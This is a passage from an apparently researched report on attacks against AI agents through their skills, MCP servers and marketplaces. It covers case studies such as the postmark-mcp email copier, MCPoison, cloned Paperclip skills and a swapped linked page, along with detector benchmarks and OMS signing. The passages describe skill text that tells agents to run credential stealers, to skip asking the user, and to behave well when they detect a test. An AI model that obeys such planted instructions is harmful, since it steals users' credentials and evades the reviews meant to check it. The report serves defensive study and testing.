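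Liu and colleagues set the strictest standard of proof. They searched the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords for it to steal, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers independently examined those 762, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged the abuse at least probable.

That procedure misses attacks that don't start within the 60-second test. To estimate how many, the researchers read 413 of the rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that took several sessions to carry out. If the same share held across all 4,130 rejected candidates, there would be about 80 more malicious skills, raising the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, code that didn't run during the test. If all such skills were malicious, the rate would be about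 4%. That is unlikely, since dormant code can be harmless, but the study doesn't show how much of it was harmless.

Automated flags produce the highest estimates of how many components are malicious, but they are the weakest evidence. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding GitHub project, they considered only 15 still suspicious, or 0.52% of those compared. They had to leave out ClawHub because its skills have no GitHub project to compare them with, so the result provides little evidence about the marketplace where ClawHavoc took place.

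All of these rates are per listing, and a few attackers produce most of the malicious listings. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and one publisher was behind 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also traced them mainly to a few large campaigns. These rates therefore depend heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads before someone intervenes. A skill picked at random from a large index is very probably not malicious, but about one in eight skills on ClawHub was malicious in the first days of February.

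### When the agent chooses

Agents increasingly choose skills for their users. An OpenClaw agent can search ClawHub, compare the results and install a skill on its own. Saha and colleagues tested how much the wording of a skill's description affects that choice. For each of 100 skills, they made four variants that each added one sentence of self-promotion to the description and changed nothing else. They then gave an agent a task and had it choose between the original and one variant. Across four models, with 2,000 trials per model, agents chose the variant 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Two of the models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, chose it more than 80% of the time.

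None of the experiment's four variants added a neutral sentence, so some of the effect may come from the longer description. The experiment also offered two equivalent skills, whereas a real search returns many that differ in what they can do. Even so, the preference appeared in every model tested and for every kind of added sentence, and the publisher controls the description completely.

Silverfort saw something similar outside the laboratory. Its researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the agent recommended their test skill. It gave the skill's top score as the reason, but the researchers had inflated that score by faking downloads.

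Fake popularity fools people too, but an attacker can prepare more thoroughly for an agent. Anyone can run the same model in private, test descriptions until the model reliably chooses one, and then publish it to every user whose agent relies on that model. Delegating to an agent also removes a chance for a person to notice the fraud. The original ClawHavoc lure depended largely on a person copying a command into a terminal, and some people will have hesitated. In the May version, according to Unit 42, the agent could carry out that step itself. A company can reduce this risk by limiting its agents to skills that a person has approved. A persuasive description can then affect only which approved skill an agent uses.

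## How an accepted component changes later

A user approves a component as it is that day, but the agent may go on using it for months. During that time, the publisher, a colleague or the owner of a linked web page can change what the component does. Security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines the term more narrowly. Its definition covers only malicious changes that a tool's provider makes after the user has consented and that do not trigger a new request for consent.

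### Routes

The simplest way for an accepted component to change is through an automatic update, if the user has not pinned it to one version. It can also change without a new version number when a branch or tag moves. On GitHub, a branch is a name for the latest state of a line of work, so its contents change with every commit (a saved set of edits). A tag such as "v1.0" normally marks one fixed state, but the repository's owner can move it to another. If a marketplace listing points to a branch, users get whatever files the branch contains when they download the component.

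The operator of an MCP server can edit a tool definition at any time. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), the protocol gives the agent's program no built-in way to detect a change made after approval. The specification also doesn't require a log of tool calls, so there may be no record of what the agent did under the new definition. Bhatt and colleagues add that these programs typically recognise an approved tool by its name and don't recheck the full definition at each call.

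The operator can also change the code behind a tool without changing its definition. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a wallpaper tool that begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, while its version label stays at 1.0. This theft would work only if the server ran on the user's own machine. If the server is remote, the user cannot see its code, and even pinned tool definitions would not reveal that the code had changed.

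Somebody can also replace a web page that a component's files tell the agent to follow, without changing the files themselves. Or the component can pass to a new owner through a sale, handover or account takeover, and keep its name, download count and users. A registry may be unable to distinguish a change of owner from routine maintenance. None of the four cases below began with a change of owner.

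Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread a harmful change over many small edits, none of which looks alarming by itself. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it might accept them all. Comparing the newest version with the one the user originally approved would show the combined effect.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had an official MCP server on GitHub in September 2025. It later explained that it had not published that server on npm. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it there as "postmark-mcp". Fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. Koi, whose software flagged the release, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

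The rug pull arrived in an ordinary package update. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version was safe until they changed the pin. Users could have seen the new version number and the change on line 231 of the source code. The agent gave no warning because the tool still sent emails successfully, but the extra recipient did appear in email logs. A careful user might never have installed the package, which was already impersonating Postmark before the update and was not among the company's official resources.

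The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, only two days before the harmful release, so the clean versions had little time to earn anyone's trust. This conflicts with Koi's account of a trusted tool that was legitimate for months before it became malware.

The number of victims is also uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and counted each of those as a separate organisation. This gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, figures that Koi called a guess.

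### MCPoison

The code editor Cursor lets a project include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command that starts it. Developers who share a project through a repository also share this file. Cursor used to ask each user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the approval applied only to the entry's name. Someone with write access to the repository could add a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command on their machines every time they opened the project.

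Cursor would not have shown the user the change, although the repository's history would have contained the edited line. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released a fix on 29 July, and Check Point published the details on 5 August. The flaw scored 7.2 on the CVSS severity scale, and the security company Tenable reports that nobody exploited it before disclosure.

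After the fix, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. This blocks the attack that Check Point demonstrated, but the prompt covers only the entry's text. If an entry tells Cursor to start the newest release of a package, that text stays the same when the publisher adds a harmful line to the package. A postmark-mcp user with such an entry would have received version 1.0.16 without a prompt.

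### The cloned skills on skills.sh

On 2 July 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and copied Paperclip's whole repository into it, including its skills. Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose real organisation is called paperclipai. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the copied skills were gaining installs on skills.sh by 5 July, when they were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document in seven places. It contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day.

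Because skills.sh takes its files from GitHub, the listing followed the repository, and the skills kept their names and the install counts they had built up while clean. Users could have noticed that the organisation's name was slightly wrong. The new document was also visible in the repository, but the main skill files described legitimate tasks. An agent opened the document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

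Zenity reported the campaign at the start of August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours. By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Vercel counts every install, not unique users, and the total combines several skills from one repository that refer to each other, so one person could account for many installs. Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials.

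The clean period mattered mostly for people who installed the skill later. Someone who installed it on 5 July and never updated it should still have had the harmless files. Someone who installed it on 20 July immediately got the harmful version, which had a reputation that the harmless version had helped to earn. Nothing changed after that person approved the skill, so a tool that monitors installed components for changes would not have helped.

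The same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI with similar credential-stealing code. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found hundreds of package names reserved for future attacks, with the packages still empty and so containing nothing a reviewer would object to.

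### AIR's linked page

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated an attack in which the component itself never changed. Its skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch and sent the agent to an online documentation page for setup instructions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars accepted the skill a few days after AIR submitted it, and that AIR then advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

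The link first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. Based on these messages, AIR put the number of agents it had reached at roughly 26,000. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR had a commercial interest in a large one because it was launching its own managed skill marketplace.

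The method is better established than the count. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found that the skill file was still available in September. The file contained no malicious code. It told the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative and to handle the installation without troubling the user. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write instructions for a new and changing tool in the same way. A user could have noticed only the web address, which contained the product's name but did not belong to Google.

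The skill's digest did not change when AIR replaced the page. Comparing files would have revealed a change in the other three cases, but here a defender would also have needed a saved copy of the page. Many published skills rely on outside instructions and are open to the same attack.

### How often components change anyway

Harmful changes are hard to pick out because harmless ones are so common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change in the public MCP registry. It covered all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and their 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons, to find changes in the description, packages and remote addresses.

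Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of these. The table below lists the most common changes, and a server can appear in several rows.

| Change to the listing | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
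| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if a server's identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination behind them changes. By that definition, 40.6% of the servers changed silently. Most of these changes were probably less serious than the word "silent" suggests, because the definition includes every rewritten description, even if the publisher only clarified the wording.

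The moves to another host are more worrying because a user's data may go to a different company. Kraishan calls them the closest thing to a rug pull that registry data can show, but does not claim that any of the 370 was malicious and expects most were routine migrations. The registry data doesn't show whether a move was a migration or a takeover. It is also unclear how many existing users a move affects, because Kraishan writes that programs look up a server's name when they install it, so a program that has stored the old address may keep using it.

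Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review is out of date on the day of installation. That conclusion is too strong if the study measured time from first publication, as it appears to have done, because publishers may have been correcting new listings, and most users install a server some time after publication.

The largest gap in the census is that the registry does not version tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. A publisher can rewrite every instruction that a server gives to the model without changing the registry's history. The 51.1% figure therefore covers changes to the listings but not to the tool definitions, the text that most directly affects an agent.

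For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm and compared the tools in each server's earliest and latest versions. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. The servers averaged 18 versions each, so these were unusually active projects. The researchers also tested remote servers weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

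Edits made without malicious intent can also alter an agent's behaviour. In the same study, a language model made realistic changes to 123 servers, such as adding a tool or rewording a description, and agents attempted 201 tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Additions and modifications caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools had almost no effect. A company monitoring only its agents' results would have recorded behavioural drift in both models without any attack.

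The evidence on skills is less complete. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that a small group, mostly skills tied to a particular software project, accounted for most of the frequent changes. They included only skills with more than three commits, so their data can't show what share of all skills ever change. They also found that few of the edits developers made for security reasons reduced the risks reported by a scanner. A note describing an update as a security fix is therefore weak evidence that the update made the skill safer.

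Many users have copies that no longer follow the original. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, reconstructed how skills spread between GitHub repositories and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Most copies would therefore miss both harmful edits and fixes made at the source. Zenity warns that copies of the altered Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories.

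### Whether change predicts trouble

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for security weaknesses. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those that had changed silently had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one.

These findings are possible weaknesses, not attacks. Most of the high-severity ones concern servers that are open to the network without proper access control. The scanner searches for patterns in text. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and found that 165 were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. For the findings about open servers, precision was 0.71. The sample drew equally from seven types of weakness, so the scanner's precision across all its findings may be different.

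Kraishan suggests that loosely managed projects produce both frequent changes and weak code. Code size may also contribute. Servers with more code had more findings and may also change more often, but the figure of 2.96 is not adjusted for size. A silent change may be a reason to examine a server's code sooner, but it is not evidence of tampering. The scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers whose code it covered, although it would have missed disguised ones.

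### An alarm on every change

Suppose a company uses 100 MCP servers that change at the average rate of the 8,900 in Kraishan's census. Over the census period, which was at most a year, an alarm on every new version would have gone off about 418 times. An alarm on every recorded change to a listing would have gone off about 187 times, only about five of them for a move to another host. A few publishers who constantly release new versions raise these averages, but the figures exclude changes to tool definitions, which would add more alarms.

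Nobody has measured what share of changes are attacks. If it were one in 1,000, the company would review listing changes for more than five years, on average, before finding an attack. Every harmless change sets off this kind of alarm, so its false alarm rate is 100%. A developer who has approved fifty harmless prompts in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and Cursor's rule of asking for approval again after even an added space carries the same risk. The alarms would still be useful as a log, because after an incident the company could look up when each component had changed.

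The company could choose to respond only to the changes that seem most dangerous. Kraishan recommends that registries require the user's consent again when a component moves to another host. These moves were 441 of the 16,627 recorded changes, or less than 3%, so a person could realistically look into each one. But this rule would not have caught any of the four cases above. The postmark-mcp developer released a new version of a package, the MCPoison attack replaced a local command, the Paperclip clones stayed on GitHub, and AIR kept the same web address.

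Ignoring rewritten descriptions would remove another 4,909 alarms, but an attacker could exploit that exemption because the model relies on descriptions to choose its tools. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. The postmark-mcp developer copied every email by adding just one line, and a harmless correction can be just as short, so someone has to work out what the new line does.

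## Inspecting a component before it is installed

A reviewer can learn what a component does by reading its files or by running it. The table shows the main methods. Behavioural integrity verification, which compares a component's declared capabilities with its actual ones, combines several of them.

| Method | Input | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The text of the files | Matching lines, each with a severity | Harm that no rule describes |
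| Language model as reviewer | The files, in a prompt with a list of things to look for | A verdict with reasons | Anything outside the prompt, and text that misleads the model |
| Formal static analysis | The files and the declared permissions | A list of violations, or a proof that there are none of a certain kind | Behaviour that the analysis does not model |
| Sandbox test | The component, an agent and a task | A record of actions and a verdict | Actions that don't happen during the test |

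### Rules and language models

A pattern rule describes text to look for, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Rules are fast and always give the same result for the same file. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for known software with known flaws, where they cause almost no false alarms.

Skills are harder to scan this way because honest instructions often mention the same commands as hostile ones. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which has 71 patterns, on the skills used at Workloft, a small company. The scanner flagged 39 of the 53 skills and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins. Some of those plugins taught the agent to write commands and hooks, so they almost had to include examples. Churchill ran the scanner without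 a language model, and using one might have ruled out some of the findings.

A language model can consider a sentence in context and might notice, for example, that saving each invoice to a shared folder has nothing to do with the invoice skill's stated purpose. But a hostile skill can contain text addressed to the model reviewing it, so the auditor that Yang and colleagues built treats everything it reads as untrusted. According to Snyk's *Technical Report*, simple prompts are not enough to judge a skill's instructions.

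In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised real malicious skills without changing the skills' behaviour, and most of the disguised skills passed most of the static scanners tested. A clean static scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe if an attacker could have expected the scan.

### SkillFortify

Most scanners look for signs of known attacks. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, instead set out to prove that a skill cannot exceed its declared capabilities. The resulting tool, SkillFortify, uses four ordered levels of access:

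none < read < write < admin

The admin level includes the power to grant access to others. A skill has one level for each of eight resources: the filesystem, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. The skill passes if, for every resource r, the level that the analyser infers from its files, I(r), is no higher than the level that the skill declares, D(r).

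The analyser infers access levels with fixed rules. A web address implies at least read access to the network, an upload implies write access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. Suppose the invoice skill declares read access to files and write access to the network and shell. Its script needs exactly those levels, so the skill passes. If someone adds a line that reads environment variables, the inferred level I(environment) rises to read while the declared level D(environment) is still none, and the analyser reports a violation.

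Bhardwaj proves that if there are no violations, no run of the skill can access a resource above its declared level. The proof assumes that I(r) is never lower than the skill's real access, which the rules can ensure only for behaviour they recognise. If a skill reaches the network in a way that no rule covers, I(network) stays at none and the skill passes. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the catalogue of modelled behaviours is incomplete and does not claim that passing skills are free of malicious behaviour.

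The comparison also needs a declaration, and most published skills declare very little. Like behavioural integrity verification, it does not track where data goes, so even a full and accurate declaration leaves room for abuse. Ji and colleagues surveyed nine scanners, including SkillFortify, and found that every one left some part of a skill unread, and a proof does not cover files that the analyser never opens.

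SkillFortify also searches for known attack patterns. Bhardwaj tested it on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It flagged no benign skills, so its precision was 100%, and its F1 was 96.15%. Those figures imply a recall of 92.6%, which means it missed about 20 of the 270 malicious skills. With only 270 benign skills tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. On a marketplace of 64,000 skills, that would mean up to about 700 false alarms.

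These results may overstate the tool's performance, because its attack patterns and the malicious skills used to test it both came partly from the ClawHavoc campaign and from MalTool, a study in which a coding model wrote malicious tools. A fairer test would use attacks from sources that were not used to design the patterns.

Bhardwaj also reports that SkillFortify's information-flow analysis, which looks for sensitive data leaving the machine, found no malicious skill that the patterns had missed. However, the analysis only checks whether a skill both encodes data and contacts an outside address, without following the data from one to the other.

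### SkillDetonate

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to assess skills by what they do. It gives a skill to an unmodified coding agent in a sandbox and monitors the boundary between programs and the operating system. A program has to cross that boundary to open a file, start another program or contact the network, no matter how its code is written.

SkillDetonate controls what the agent can read. The skill's own files open normally, but a request for a sensitive file, such as a private key, returns a numbered marker instead of its contents. All other files appear not to exist. If a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate treats everything that program later writes as derived from it, even if the program compresses or encrypts the data. SkillDetonate can also follow data through the model's context, because any marker the agent outputs must have come from the corresponding file.

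A skill fails the test if it sends marked data to an address outside an approved list, writes outside approved folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. For the invoice skill, a tester could mark a sample invoice as sensitive and approve only the text-recognition service. SkillDetonate could then detect a second copy going to an attacker, which SkillFortify's comparison cannot do. But SkillDetonate would pass a script that attached a customer list to the normal upload, because the data would go to an approved address.

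Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with a Cisco scanner and with the same agent when it was simply asked whether each skill was malicious. The table gives the results for skills in their original form.

| Test set | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 synthetic attacks, share detected | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| 622 real malicious skills, share detected | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
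| 50 sound skills, share wrongly flagged | 2% | 2% | 0% |

SkillDetonate detected 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real malicious skills, averaged over original and disguised versions. Its false alarm rate was 2%, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from three alarms on 150 samples, which were versions of the same 50 skills. All 50 came from the synthetic benchmark, and harmless skills from a real marketplace may behave less predictably.

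Ji and colleagues selected the 622 real skills from a collection of 703, keeping only those whose harmful step could run in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had caught none of the other 81, its detection rate across all 703 would have been about 77%.

Most of the missed skills got through because the test agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it. Testing with a cautious model can therefore make a skill look safer than it is. Fan and colleagues found that models differ considerably in how often they follow faulty instructions, so a user's agent may follow an instruction that the test agent did not. Other attacks failed because they needed a server that had since gone offline or an account that the testers had not set up. A few exceeded the 15-minute limit.

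Without data tracing, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, down from 96.7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%. The tracing mainly helped to distinguish skills that use sensitive data from skills that steal it. SkillFortify's negative result does not rule out this benefit, because Bhardwaj counted only extra detections, and the patterns alone had produced no false alarms on that test set for a better analysis to remove.

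### Comparing detectors on attacks that work

The real skills in that experiment came from *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark for comparing detectors that contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. *MalSkillBench* generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and ran each one with a coding agent in a sandbox. It kept a skill only if the expected harm appeared in the system activity log and a language model also judged that the attack had worked. 94.5% of attacks in code passed this check, compared with 75.8% of attacks in written instructions.

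None of the 12 detectors compared performed consistently well. The highest F1 score among tools designed for skills was 88.6%. The strongest such tool caught 98.4% of the attacks in code but a far smaller share of those in written instructions. This gap is serious because more than half of the skills on ClawHub contain no code.

Tools borrowed from other fields did worse. Scanners for software packages examine the code, while defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) examine the prose. Combining their verdicts did not help much, because neither type checks how the instructions use the code. Some of the borrowed tools caught many attacks only by flagging almost everything, and one wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

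The test set can change a detector's ranking dramatically. VirusTotal's recall varied by 66 percentage points between subsets, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when only the real malicious skills were counted. Of those skills, 86.3% told users or agents to install a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from two accounts. Testing on these skills therefore mostly measures whether a detector recognises one campaign, which probably also explains why Cisco's scanner beat SkillDetonate on the real skills in their original form.

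*MalSkillBench* runs the generated attacks first, which makes its labels reliable but excludes any attack that stays inactive in a sandbox. Its results therefore provide little evidence about skills that activate only on a particular date or for a particular user or model.

### Scanning a whole marketplace

ClawHub introduced its VirusTotal scans after VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. According to Penligent, a security company, ClawHub computes a digest of each skill at publication and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no adequate record, ClawHub uploads the skill for analysis, which includes Code Insight, a feature built on Google's Gemini model.

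The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that ClawHub approves harmless skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and re-scans all active skills every day. The article also quotes OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, describing the arrangement as "one layer" of defence.

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub had four checks by April: pattern rules for code, a search for five types of prompt injection, a review by a language model, and a VirusTotal scan. Tencent judged that these could stop attacks as crude as ClawHavoc.

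That judgement was too favourable. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them were the ClawHavoc imitations of 17 May, which posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. ClawHub gave one a "Pass" and showed no verdict for the other. A third installed password-stealing malware, and VirusTotal rated it clean.

The other two skills made money for their publishers without conventional malware. Money-radar posed as an adviser on financial products. It fetched a product list from an outside server and told the agent to always use its referral links. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, which allowed the operator to buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents did. Legitimate skills can also contain referral links or make payments, so a scanner would have to detect that the publisher was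 exploiting the user.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. In June, it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42's five cases show that the checks failed, but they don't give a miss rate.

Scanners elsewhere have made similar mistakes. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that had been publishing altered copies of popular skills since July. On 26 November, skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills, with three independent audits marked as passed.

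VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on a much larger set of 35,878 skills submitted to the service. It is evidence that attackers now write skills with reviewers in mind. It is less useful for estimating how common such skills are, because submitted skills are not a random sample of any marketplace.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET classed more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious, or about one in 300. At that rate, a marketplace with 64,000 skills would contain about 213 malicious ones. A detector with SkillDetonate's results would catch about 186 of them and wrongly flag about 1,276 harmless skills, so only about one flag in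 eight would be correct.

Running every skill is also slow. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Testing 64,000 skills every day would need about 113 sandboxes running around the clock, though a company with 50 skills could test them all on one machine in about two hours. Ji and colleagues intend SkillDetonate as a single check before installation and recommend static scanning as a fast first filter.

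### What a verdict covers

Checks before installation cover only the material given to a scanner and the behaviour that occurs during a sandbox test. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR's landing-page skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA before the harmful instructions were added to the page it linked to. The list that money-radar fetches could also change after any review. Daily re-scans can catch a file that antivirus companies have newly recognised as malware, but they may not include content on other people's servers.

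Remote MCP servers are even harder to inspect because users cannot see their code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of MCP servers in a study by Ox Security ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled. The article doesn't make clear whether this figure covers all the servers or only the suspicious ones. A tester can call such a server and examine the replies, but the operator can change the code immediately afterwards.

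A sandbox test also shows only how a component behaves with particular tasks, a particular model, and the accounts and files the tester provides. The harmful part of a skill might run only when a user has a certain program installed, or only on the tenth use. A skill can also tell the agent to look for signs of a test and behave well if it finds any. Ji and colleagues suggest repeating the test with different prompts and more realistic surroundings, but accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to trigger every behaviour.

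Inspection before installation is still worthwhile because many malicious components are harmful from the start. Ox Security's study found that 82% were malicious in the first version its researchers saw, although Infosecurity Magazine's account is again unclear about which components this covers.

Ji and colleagues suggest recording a digest of the files at the time of the scan and checking it before every run, so that the verdict is applied only to the files it describes. This would reveal later changes, but it would also stop skills that legitimately update themselves. A user who downloads a component that a marketplace has already scanned also needs a way to confirm that the files are the ones the marketplace examined.

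## Signing a component and checking it on import

A publisher or marketplace can provide that confirmation by signing a component after reviewing it. NVIDIA now does this for its own agent skills and describes it as a public experiment. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the program running an agent should itself check every skill and refuse to load any that fails.

### Signing the invoice skill

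NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released in June 2025 for machine-learning models. A model, like a skill, usually consists of several files that belong together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers the whole set. If the publisher of the invoice skill used this format, the signing program would go through five steps:

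1. List the path of every file in the skill's folder.
2. Compute a digest of each file.
3. Write the list of paths and digests as a fixed sequence of bytes.
4. Sign those bytes with the publisher's secret key.
5. Save the list, the signature and the material needed to check it in a separate file, which the publisher distributes with the skill.

For the invoice skill, the list might look like this, with shortened digests:

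| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3f9a… |
| scripts/read_invoice.py | b71c… |
| requirements.lock | 08e2… |

The third step is needed because two programs can write the same list with different spacing or in a different order. The signature would then fail because the bytes differ, even though nobody had changed the skill. Metere's design avoids this with canonical JSON, a strict form of the JSON data format that allows only one way to write any given content. An OMS signature file contains the signed list itself, so the importer's program can check the exact bytes the publisher signed.

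Signing the list also prevents an attack that signing each file separately would allow. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could mix separately signed files that were never meant to work together. An attacker could put last year's script, which has a known flaw, beside this year's SKILL.md, and both files would pass verification.

In NVIDIA's skills, the signature is a file called skill.oms.sig at the top level of the folder. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers everything else in the folder by default. The publisher should sign only after scanning and review, so that the signature applies to the files the reviewers saw.

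NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* explains that the security scan covers only part of a skill's folder. For example, the scan excludes the material used to evaluate the skill, but the signature covers it. A valid signature therefore doesn't mean that the scanner read every signed file.

### One edited line and one added file

To check a skill, an importer needs the folder, the signature file and a certificate from the publisher. The certificate is the trust root in this design. NVIDIA recommends a free program for the check. Its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), says the program first verifies the signature on the list of file digests, then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the listed one.

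Suppose an attacker changes one line of SKILL.md. Its digest is now c04d… but the list contains 3f9a…, so the check fails. If the attacker also puts the new digest in the list, the signature no longer matches the list. The attacker could sign the changed list with another key, but that key would not lead back to the certificate that the importer accepts. Verification also fails if a file is removed, as it did when Red Hat deleted a configuration file from a signed model.

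The importer's copy of the certificate therefore has to be genuine. NVIDIA instructs users to download it from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. Anyone who took over that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user who downloaded all three. A company can reduce this risk by confirming the certificate once through another channel and keeping its own copy.

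If the attacker leaves the signed files alone and adds a document called setup.md, all three listed digests still match, but the skill fails a strict check because the folder contains a file that isn't on the list. NVIDIA's documentation also describes an option, `--ignore-unsigned-files`, that makes the program ignore extra files, so the altered skill passes.

The extra document can still do harm, because an agent that looks through the folder may read and follow it. The option has legitimate uses, for instance when a script leaves temporary files in its own folder. NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production use unless a company has a documented reason to allow additions. But both example commands in NVIDIA's announcement of signed skills include the lenient option, so developers who copy them will get the weaker check.

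An importer should run the check on the folder the agent will load, because a check on the download cannot detect changes made during installation. Any later edit to a signed file, even by the user, makes the check fail until somebody signs the new version.

### An import procedure that refuses on any error

NVIDIA's command reports whether a skill passed, but the user has to run it and act on the result. Metere builds the check into the agent's program. In this design, a skill consists of three parts:

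Skill = (M, content, σ)

The manifest M has five required fields: a confidentiality label and the skill's capabilities, signer, version and verification level. The content is SKILL.md and the skill's other files. The signature σ covers both M and the content, so an attacker can't widen the declared permissions without invalidating the signature, even if the files are unchanged.

The trust root lists each accepted signer's public key and the highest confidentiality label that signer may approve. The operator locks this list before the agent reads anything from outside, so that neither a skill nor a web page can add a signer. The program then takes each skill through seven steps:

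1. Read the manifest, and reject it if a required field is missing or a field is unknown.
2. Find the signer in the trust root.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and content.
4. Check that the signer may approve skills with this confidentiality label.
5. Check that the person running the agent may use skills with this label.
6. Check that the signer may vouch for the verification level in the manifest.
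7. Register the declared capabilities with the gate, the part of the program that later allows or blocks each action.

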